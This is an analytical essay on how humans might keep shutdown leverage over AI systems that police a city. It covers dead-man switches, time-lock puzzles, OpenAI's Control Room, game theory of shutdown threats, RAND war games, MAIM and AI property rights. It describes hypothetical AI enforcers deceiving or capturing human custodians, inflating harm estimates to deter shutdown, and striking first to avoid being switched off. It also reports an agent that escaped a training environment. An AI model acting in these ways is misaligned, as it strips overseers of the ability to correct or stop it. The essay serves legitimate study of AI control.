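Each new British prime minister writes four letters by hand, one for each of the navy's submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A submarine's captain would open the letter if an attack had destroyed the British government. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

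The British government acknowledges its letters of last resort to submarine captains but keeps their contents secret. Historians and former officials usually list four possible instructions: retaliate, hold fire, put the submarine under an ally's command, or use your own judgement. The government hasn't published how a captain would establish that it was gone, but the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. That check would fail if AI enforcers ran the BBC, since they could keep Radio 4 on the air with synthetic presenters.

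### Automatic and delegated response

In an automatic response, machines act as soon as sensor readings meet set conditions, while a delegated response leaves the decision to someone who is still alive. The letters delegate the decision to the captain, at least in part. Perimeter delegated it to its bunker officers if Yarynich was right, but was automatic if Korobushin was.

Delegation allows someone to notice when the sensors are wrong. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. An automatic system acting on the same data might have started a war.

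But a delegate is also another person for AI enforcers to capture or deceive. People guarding explosives under a warehouse would live in a city that AI police patrol, so they would find it harder to hide than a submarine crew in the ocean. For a chip licence, an automatic stop seems better, because the custodians can reverse a mistake with a signature. A mistaken retaliation is permanent, so it's worth having a person decide, even though the AI police may reach that person first.

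### Time-lock puzzles

People might also threaten to publish something if they fall silent, such as a method for disabling the police's chips. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a way to delay publication in their 1996 paper on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle encrypts a message so that reading it takes a chosen amount of computing, and adding more computers doesn't speed up the work.

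Suppose the minister picks two secret prime numbers, 23 and 47, and publishes their product, 1,081. To solve the puzzle, you start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1,081:

4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1,048, 8, 64, 853

The last number, 853, unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would finish no sooner than one.

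The minister has to know the answer when creating the puzzle, and can use the secret primes to calculate it quickly. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Anyone who knows the primes can subtract 22 × 46 = 1,012 from that power without changing the remainder, which leaves 12. 2¹² is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 853 when divided by 1,081. Real puzzles can require trillions of squarings and use primes hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to recover from their product in a reasonable time.

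The delay depends on how fast computers become. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. At the time, a team with specialised hardware was close to solving it in about two months. AI enforcers would probably have the fastest hardware, so they could read the minister's message before the public did.

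A time-lock puzzle also takes the same number of squarings to solve whether the minister is in prison or on holiday. Once people have copies of the puzzle, the minister can't recall those copies if the police start obeying orders again. Somebody has to check for the minister's silence if publication is to depend on it. The minister could give shares of the decryption key to several custodians, who would publish them after two missed phone calls. The AI police could then bribe, deceive or arrest those custodians, just as they could the custodians who sign the licences.

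### OpenAI's automated shutdown

A person or a simple device usually sets off the triggers described above, but OpenAI plans to have AI systems do it. In its August 2026 account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes its end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". According to The Next Web (2026), the company told House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, but it didn't provide the logs from the July breach.

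The main argument for automation is speed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could keep going for an hour. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had got online from a training environment (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

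People can also miss a warning for weeks. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know the board existed or why it mattered.

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can halt research jobs. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each job gets an identity number, and the software running the model checks that number with Control Room before producing output. If a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and rejects its later requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

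If OpenAI's Control Room itself goes down, the models stop too. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest. A mistaken stop there wastes some research time, so OpenAI can accept a far shorter grace period than a city could for its police.

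Control Room is therefore default-off if its own service fails. For the people in charge, it is command-off, because a job that has permission continues until a person or a monitor orders it to stop. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that jobs would stop if OpenAI's staff fell silent.

The monitor is itself an AI model. According to The Insider, the monitor detected September's incident, which is some evidence that the approach works. But if the police's off switch depended on such a monitor, people would again be relying on one AI system to act against another. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so its own staff may come to depend on AI in a similar way.

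Humans could still gain from an AI monitor if they kept a separate switch. Suppose the AI police can run only while their licence is valid and the monitor has not ordered a stop. The monitor can halt them within seconds, but only the human custodians can restart them. If the monitor fails or defects, the custodians can still stop the police by letting the licence expire. This arrangement would cause more false stops, and the monitor could extract concessions from the city by threatening to shut down the police.

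### Why a secret trigger cannot deter

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but hasn't announced it yet, so an American general attacks without knowing it exists. The real Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. The public learned about it only in 1993, from Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer.

Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said in a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch at the first warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. Only those leaders had to know about it for this to work. A reliable default-off switch could calm the police's custodians in the same way, since they wouldn't have to stop the police at the first rumour of a revolt for fear of being unable to stop them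 later.

To deter AI enforcers, though, humans have to tell them about the trigger, which also tells them what to attack. This matters little for a chip lock. Petrie has published his design, and its security depends on the private key staying secret. The AI police would also learn about the lock the first time a licence expired. But the police could dig up explosives under a warehouse once they knew where to look. Humans could announce that the explosives exist without revealing where they are, but the AI police would then have to judge whether the announcement was a bluff.

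## Whether the threat to shut down would be believed

A lever can work perfectly and still deter nobody. If AI police can see that a shutdown would hurt the minister's own city more than giving in would, they will treat the threat as a bluff. A simple way to check for this, taken from game theory, is to write down what each side would gain and lose, then work backwards from the last decision.

### A two-step game

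We can model the dispute as a game between two players. The enforcers are the AI police and the freight company's managers, and the humans are the minister and custodians. The enforcers first decide whether to override a human claim, in this case the teachers' dividend. If they do, the humans decide whether to pull the lever. All values are in units of $4 million, so the $400 million dividend is worth 100.

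Let p be the chance that the lever works, L the value it would recover, and C the harm that the shutdown does to humans. They suffer this harm even if the lever fails, for example because the ambulance software goes down while the police keep running on generators. They therefore pull the lever only if

pL > C

With p = 0.5 and L = 100, the left side is 50, so the humans pull the lever if C is 20 but not if C is 80.

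Now let G be what the enforcers gain by overriding the claim, D what they lose if the lever stops them, and u the chance that the humans act. The enforcers hold back only if

upD > G

With p = 0.5, D = 200 and G = 60, u has to be more than 0.6.

If the enforcers know the exact value of C, they know what the humans will do. At C = 20 the humans will certainly act, so the enforcers expect to lose 100 for a gain of 60, and they pay the dividend. At C = 80 the humans won't act, and the enforcers keep the money. Values of u between 0 and 1 arise when the enforcers are unsure of C. Suppose they think C is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80. The chance that it is below 50 is then one half, which is too low to deter them. If the range were 10 to 70, the chance would be two thirds and they would pay.

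If the lever is made more reliable, raising p to 0.9, the humans are willing to act even at C = 80, and the enforcers then hold back if u is more than about 0.33.

All these numbers are invented, and D is the hardest to estimate. A police system with copies running abroad might lose very little in a shutdown, and nobody knows what an AI system would count as a loss.

### What dependence on AI does to the threat

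When a city first hands its policing to AI, many former officers and dispatchers still know how to do the work, so C is small. C grows as other services move onto the same chips. In this table, p is 0.5 and L is 100 throughout.

| What a shutdown would disrupt | C | pL − C |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 20 | +30 |
| Police and bank payments | 35 | +15 |
| Police, bank payments and grid control | 60 | −10 |
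| Police, bank payments, grid control, hospitals and water | 80 | −30 |

The threat stops being credible once control of the grid is transferred, even though nobody has tampered with the lever and the minister has the same keys and legal powers as before. To make the threat credible again at C = 80, engineers would have to make the lever work more than 80% of the time. This would probably be harder than before, because the crews who knew the breakers would have left.

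Dependence also increases what humans stand to lose if AI stops honouring their claims. But the enforcers could take the 100 in ten instalments of 10. Each time, the humans could expect to recover only 5 by pulling the lever, so even at C = 20 they would not pull it, and they would end up losing everything. A minister who treated the first loss of 10 as an attack on the whole 100 would have a reason to act, but the threat would deter the enforcers only if they believed the minister saw it that way.

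### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

The closest evidence on how officials might behave comes from role-playing. Smith and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results in October. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth run, and the rest were analysts.

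In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the intelligence agencies couldn't tell who was behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

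The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so they looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

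In the two-step game, this kind of doubt lowers u. Suppose the humans would pull the lever with probability 0.9 if they were sure the police had defied them, and not at all otherwise. If there is a 60% chance that they will be sure in time, u is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is just too low to deter. AI police could exploit this by making defiance look like a lost order, a software fault or a foreign hack. But confusion doesn't always help the attacker. The RAND players said uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

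In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they thought the government would be bad at it. They didn't know which systems to unplug first or what the wider social and economic effects would be, so they had no good estimate of p or C. A minister in a country run by AI would have to get those estimates from AI systems, which could discourage a shutdown by exaggerating the harm.

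RAND designed the exercises to find out what officials would need to know, and the results don't measure how often officials would order a shutdown. Acting was also easier in the scenario than in the teachers' dispute, because people had already died and the players weren't relying on the rogue agents to police their streets.

### Smaller shutdowns

If a full shutdown would harm humans too much for the threat to be believed, they could threaten a partial one. Suppose that shutting down a fraction f of the system does 80f of harm to the humans and, if it works, 200f of harm to the enforcers. Suppose also that a successful partial shutdown would still persuade the enforcers to hand over the full 100. The humans are willing to carry out the threat if 80f is less than 50, so f must be below 0.625. The enforcers are deterred if 0.5 × 200f is more than 60, so f must be above 0.6.

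A threat to shut down 61% of the system would therefore work, although a threat to shut down all of it would fail. But the range of threats that would work is too narrow for anyone to find by guessing. A threat to shut down 10% would be easy to believe, since the humans would lose only 8 by carrying it out, but it would deter only enforcers who stood to gain less than 10.

Choosing which systems to shut down helps more than adjusting the fraction shut down. If the police ran on separate chips from the hospitals and water pumps, a full shutdown of the police might cause a harm of 40 instead of 80. A threat to shut down any fraction above 0.6 would then be both believable and sufficient. Players in the RAND exercises asked for a similar ability, to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything. In two of the runs, players also raised security and civil-rights concerns about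 building off switches into so many networked products.

Humans could also increase the pressure gradually, for example by slowing the police's chips a little more each week. The first step would show both sides whether the lever works, and the enforcers could give in before anyone suffered much. But the enforcers could also use the time to look for a way around the lever.

### Leaving something to chance

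Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that people who threaten an action that would hurt both sides must generally say that they will act. If they say only that they may act, they admit that they can still back out, and their opponent will expect them to. He makes an exception when the person making the threat doesn't fully control the outcome and is in effect saying, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

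Schelling's example is two people in a boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip us over and drown us both," the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, which might tip it over, the other has a reason to row. Schelling also imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if it lands on the wrong number. Its owner sets it going and shows the enemy that nobody can stop it until the enemy complies.

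The custodians could build a version of this box. Suppose that in every week the dividend remains unpaid, a device has a one in twenty chance of triggering the full shutdown. The expected harm to the city is 0.05 × 80 = 4 a week, which the minister might accept even though a certain harm of 80 would be too much. For the enforcers, every week looks like the one before, so if it makes sense to hold out this week, it will make sense next week too. They would keep holding out until the shutdown came. They therefore have to compare a gain of 60 with an expected loss of 0.5 × 200 = 100, and they do better by paying at once. (This assumes that they mind a later loss as much as an immediate one.)

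A few weeks without a shutdown do not weaken the threat. As Schelling points out, someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next round is safer. But the city's cumulative risk keeps rising, and the chance of a shutdown at some point since the start passes one half by the fourteenth week. If the custodians can still switch the device off, they will be tempted to, and the enforcers may hold out in the hope that they do.

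A risk like this can also exist without anyone deciding to stop the police. Suppose the quorum is five of seven and a bitter dispute raises each custodian's chance of being absent from 10% to 20%, because some stay away in protest and others are afraid to travel. The chance that a renewal round fails then rises from 2.6% to about 15%. The public could also create a risk. Players in two of the RAND exercises disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. The enforcers might take an angry crowd on its way to a data centre more seriously than a minister, because the minister can't call the crowd off.

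The enforcers must also be unable to control the risk. AI police could reduce it by sending cars to bring missing custodians to the ceremony, or by surrounding the data centre with guards. The AI police might also decide that a lever which could be triggered by accident was too dangerous to leave under human control.

### Taking the decision out of human hands

A default-off switch makes it easier to stop the police, since they stop if nobody does anything, but it doesn't make stopping them any more attractive. Custodians who expect a shutdown to do 80 of harm can just sign the next licence, so the switch doesn't automatically commit them to a shutdown.

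To commit themselves, the custodians would have to give up the option of signing. Their signing devices could be built to stop working while a court judgment remained unpaid, and only a key held by a human court clerk could record the payment. The humans would then be certain to "act" whatever the value of C, so the enforcers would expect to lose 100 and would pay. Schelling similarly describes the American troops stationed in Europe during the Cold War as a way to convince the Soviet Union that a war there would involve the United States, whether or not the Americans wanted to join it.

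Suppose that if the custodians didn't have this device, the enforcers would certainly keep the dividend and the humans would lose 100. With the device, the humans lose nothing if the enforcers pay. If the enforcers refuse anyway, the humans lose the 100, suffer 80 of harm and recover 50 on average, for a net loss of 130. The device is therefore worth having as long as the enforcers refuse less than 77% of the time.

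That calculation overstates the device's value because it ignores mistakes and abuse. A clerk who forgot to record a payment would shut down the city's police, and a corrupt judge could do the same with a false judgment. Safety therefore also requires a way to cancel a mistaken shutdown. But if the custodians can cancel one, everyone in the city will demand that they do so as soon as the ambulances stop, and the enforcers will count on that.

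A weaker commitment leaves the choice open but penalises backing down. Suppose the law forced an election whenever the custodians renewed the police's licence while a judgment was unpaid, and avoiding an election was worth 40 to the minister. Pulling the lever would leave the minister 30 worse off on balance and backing down would leave the minister 40 worse off, so the minister would pull it. This makes the threat believable, but only by giving the minister a private reason to harm the city.

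### Fallback and drills

A fallback is whatever keeps essential services going while AI is off, such as trained people, hand-operated valves or simpler software. If a fallback cut C from 80 to 30, the humans would shut the AI down without gambling or committing themselves in advance. It would also make accidental shutdowns less harmful, so the custodians could choose a shorter grace period or a stricter quorum.

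Fallbacks would cost money every year, even without a dispute. Keeping 500 people on standby to patrol, dispatch ambulances and run the pumps might cost $40 million a year at $80,000 each. That is 10 units, or a tenth of the dividend at stake.

One proposal would require hospitals, utilities and factories to show that they can run for 72 hours without AI. Each would write down what triggers the switch to manual control, name someone with the authority to order it, and run timed drills. Once the AI was back in use, it would only give advice at first, while people compared its suggestions with their own decisions. Another proposal would require AI companies to keep an older, weaker model ready and move customers to it if they have to shut down the main one. Rules that require hospitals to have backup generators are similar. An older model would be cheaper than 500 people, but it would still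 be an AI system, and it might share the newer model's flaws.

A three-day fallback may be too short to make the enforcers give in. If they lose 20 for each day of shutdown, and the lever has a one in two chance of working, their expected loss over three days is 30. Their gain is 60, so they could wait for the fallback to run out. The fallback would have to last more than six days for their expected loss to exceed their gain.

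The crash of Air France flight 447 shows why a written plan isn't enough. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew pulled it into a stall, didn't recognise what was happening, and hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had never been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

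Pilots lose some skills faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the moving map, working out what to do next, and noticing failed instruments. This suggests that a city's reserve police might remember how to drive and make an arrest but struggle to decide where to send the cars.

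Evidence from work with AI also suggests that skills can fade within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

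Manual operation has worked in a real attack. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because Ukraine still had the crews and manual breakers, and because the hackers didn't control the police, who could have kept the crews out.

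Drills keep skills fresh and also affect whether the threat is believed. If AI police watch a city get through a week without them, they learn that C is low, and the threat becomes easier to believe without any announcement. A failed drill would show them that C is high. The city could keep the results secret by recording them only on paper, but it would be hard to hide a week of burst pipes and late ambulances from the systems that normally deal with them.

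### Sabotage between states

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff between states that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of this would discourage anyone from trying. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres. The three writers say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, as others once did with nuclear weapons, and are not calling for attacks.

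Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. A first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

(cost of striking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

If a strike costs 10, retaliation would do 1,000 of damage and the chance of success is 10%, victory must be worth more than 9,100 to justify the strike. If the chance of success is 90%, it need only be worth more than about 122. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation offers no such protection in a race to build human-level AI, because the winner would be too powerful for the loser to hit back. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had earlier raised a related objection, that MAIM would lack the reliable retaliation behind nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best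 Option* that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because states would sabotage the project before anybody won, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme.

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep trying. In the two-step game, D is then no larger than G, so upD cannot exceed G. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. They add that rivals could steer the state towards safer methods by reserving their harshest threats for the most dangerous ones.

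*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says sabotage probably couldn't do more than delay a project. Its author has taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI work, and has not seen one in which this stopped development. States might then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is more likely to lead to war. This limit doesn't apply to AI enforcers in the same way, because stopping the police takes away much more than the dividend they withheld. That is why D is more than three times G in the example.

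Humans facing AI enforcers would also find it easier to say what they object to than states trying to limit each other's AI research. The MIRI essay argues that states can't agree on a clear, observable limit for that research, because progress is gradual and hard to see from abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is acceptable. They point out that nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a response. A court judgment has a sum and a deadline, so both sides can tell whether the company has paid. The enforcers could still test the limit by paying a week late, or by paying only $390 million.

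In most other ways, the comparison makes human levers look stronger than they are. A state that sabotages a rival's data centre risks a counterattack, but its own hospitals and police keep working, whereas humans who shut down AI enforcers cut off services they depend on. The state would also be using its own spies and armed forces against an unfinished AI, while the minister would be acting against systems that already run the country, with no other army to call on. Governments also have long experience of judging how other governments react to threats, but the RAND players, faced with an AI that didn't communicate, had no idea what its goals were and so asked for an analysis of its psychology.

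One of MIRI's seven conditions for deterrence is that the threatened party responds at all to what it stands to gain or lose, and all the others depend on it. The enforcers in the two-step game do so by assumption. Real enforcers might pursue a goal so single-mindedly that no loss would change their behaviour, or they might misjudge how humans think. A shutdown could still stop such a system if the lever worked, but threatening one would achieve nothing.

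Deterrence by sabotage also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), their security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the technology, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The minister could end up in a similar position if AI enforcers learned to block the switches that stop a single agent or police station. The only threat left would be to cut power to whole districts, including their hospitals. C would then be at its highest, and the enforcers would have the least reason to believe the threat.

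## Whether humans need a lever, and whether holding one provokes attack

Humans would need no lever if AI enforcers had their own reasons to pay the teachers. A lever could even do harm, because AI police that would otherwise have left human property alone might attack the custodians for fear of being switched off.

### The fear of being next

Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win the war if Alaska resisted. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi thinks they don't do this mainly because everyone else would start to worry about being next, though he allows that other Americans also care about Alaskans. People who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing, so even those who keep their property soon find little to buy.

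Assadi expects the same logic to hold among AIs if there are many of them, they own property, and none can take over alone. If AIs robbed humans, they would show one another that owners can lose everything. An AI would therefore leave human property alone to protect its own. It wouldn't have to like humans, fear them or need their work, so people could live entirely on rents and dividends, as the retired teachers do.

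His main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. He says in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations can't have caused all of the decline.

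Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objected that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing and leave every working AI alone. Assadi replied that weaker AIs would expect to become obsolete too. An AI that had saved for years and then lost its work to a newer model would be in the same position as humans, with property but nothing to contribute. It would not want a rule that those who produce nothing lose what they own.

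That fear has to be quite strong to protect anyone. Suppose humans own 30% of everything, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI that owned 7% of the world now owns 10%. Let q be the chance that it later loses everything because seizure has become normal. It can expect to end up with

10 × (1 − q)

percent of the world, which is worse than keeping its 7% only if q is above 30%. In general, q has to be larger than the share that humans own. If humans own 80%, an AI with 2% can also reach 10% by joining in, and only a risk above 80% would put it off.

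A fall in output after a seizure would make humans safer. If the seizure halved the value of everything, the AI's 10% would be worth what 5% was worth before. That is less than the 7% it holds when humans have a 30% share, so it would leave those humans alone even if it had no fear for itself. But 5% is more than the 2% it holds when humans have an 80% share, so they would remain in danger unless q was above 60%. Assadi's argument therefore applies more strongly to a modest human stake than to a large one, and the human stake could be very large if AIs do the work while humans keep ownership.

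The argument also concerns wholesale confiscation rather than isolated defaults. Markets survive many unpaid debts, and one missed $400 million dividend would hardly convince other AIs that property rights had collapsed.

### Hens, mice and the line around humans

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that AIs could rob humans and go on trusting one another, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if it is built. They think AIs could respect one another's property without counting humans as owners. If the line between AIs and humans is clear enough, q is close to zero.

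Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may not need human institutions to deal with one another. The AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, redesign themselves so others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them. Humans couldn't join such an arrangement, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Their last comparison is close to the pension fund's situation. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. The humans are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power.

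Assadi answers most of this. He argues that coordination is hard even for perfectly rational parties, because each has private information and can't bind its future self. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing them wouldn't prove much. One party could hide a back door in a "treaty bot", his term for a jointly built AI. He also sees no reason why AIs would line up against humans. Most possible divisions in the world never lead to war, and AIs that develop gradually inside mixed organisations might form mixed alliances. Nor does a better organised party always take what a less organised one has, as Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach.

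He accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everybody else, because it would then have nobody to reassure. He thinks runaway software improvement could cause this, and he puts the chance of such improvement at 5–10%. He also concedes that the line between AIs and humans becomes much more visible if the law denies AIs any rights. Slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

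The historical cases he discusses are less comforting than he suggests. He describes the colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out, and thinks it happened because two societies with very different technology met suddenly. He argues that the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s was a damaging mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers. But the settlers' own property stayed secure. They drew a line between themselves and the people they dispossessed, and went on buying and selling land with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to do the same.

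Assadi may still be right about a slow transition in which AIs own shares in the same companies as the teachers and rely on the same registers. But AI police might not be among those owners. If they belong to the interior ministry and earn nothing, they have no property of their own to protect.

### Guards who held the force

In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz pointed out that enforcers are players too, and can do things that the rules forbid but nothing physically prevents. Economists who design rules usually assume that somebody will enforce them. Adding guards to watch the guards doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then watch the new ones. One way he saw to end the chain was to include guardians who act honestly out of principle. A chip that checks licences is another, because it has no interests and can't be bribed,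 although people can still bribe whoever holds the key.

Rulers have often lived with guards they could not overpower. Political scientists use the term "guardianship dilemma" for the problem that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one. R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argued in 2015 that a serious foreign threat tends to keep an army loyal, because soldiers who overthrow the ruler must then face that enemy themselves, and a coup makes the fight harder. They argued that the usual case for keeping the army weak overlooks this. In their model, coups happen when the ruler and the army disagree about how serious the threat is, because the army may then have less reason to stay loyal than the ruler thinks.

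Egypt's Mamluks fit this account well. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a regiment of slave soldiers, mostly young Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. As was customary, he freed them when they finished their training, and they stayed in his service as the best troops in the country. He died in November 1249, during a French crusade. The Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders, and King Louis IX was captured in April 1250.

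The new sultan, al-Salih's son Turanshah, favoured his own followers over his father's soldiers. Chroniclers wrote that when drunk he sliced the tops off candles with his sword and said he would do the same to the Mamluk officers. On 2 May 1250, after the crusade had been beaten, the Mamluks killed him. They and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517. In 1260 a group of Mamluk officers killed another sultan, Qutuz, within weeks of his victory over the Mongols.

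Turanshah formally commanded his guards and had openly threatened them, but he had no way to carry out the threat before they reached him. The guards therefore knew what to expect and were free to act first. The officers who killed him also set a precedent that led to the killing of later sultans, much as Assadi would predict, but the risk of being killed the same way hadn't stopped them.

Under Mamluk rule, formal authority survived without force behind it. From 1261 the sultans kept a caliph in Cairo who formally conferred power on each of them but had almost none himself. Merchants kept at least some of their property, although sultans short of money sometimes seized a rich man's fortune. Human owners under AI enforcers might similarly keep their titles but receive income only at the enforcers' discretion.

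McMahon and Slantchev's reason for loyalty would be weak if AI systems already ran the armed forces and the factories. It applies only if AI police fear an outside enemy and believe that revolting against humans would leave them worse placed to fight it. A human minister would add little to the defence in that case. The enforcers would also know far more about any threat than the minister did, and the model predicts disloyalty when they have that advantage.

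### A game in which striking first pays

Turanshah's guards attacked him because they expected him to attack them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this problem as a two-player game between humans and AIs. They assume that the AIs' goals differ somewhat from human ones, and that the AIs have a chance of winning a conflict but can't be sure of it. Each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone.

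| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

A human "attack" here includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them, so pulling a lever counts as one. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values. A successful attacker takes the resources the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of the resources, and striking first is better than defending.

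This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. By attacking, the AIs get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening to shut down an AI has no effect if it expects to be deleted anyway, because it loses nothing more by misbehaving. Under present law, the company that owns an AI can delete it at any time and has good commercial reasons to replace a flawed one. The calculation about the teachers' dividend assumed that enforcers who paid it would be left running. If the AI police expect the custodians to stop them eventually anyway, they gain nothing by paying the dividend.

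The obvious fix is a law against deleting AIs. Salib and Goldstein model this as a right that changes what each side gets when AIs obey and humans exploit them. The AIs get 1,500 instead of 0, and the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. Since the AIs would get only 1,000 from a fight, they do better by obeying, and the model's outcome is peace.

That peace is fragile, however. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs might also doubt the promise, because every concession in it would reduce what humans get.

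### Trade in place of threats

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans might, for example, give an AI computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. A court can enforce that trade, but a contract not to destroy each other would be worthless because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it.

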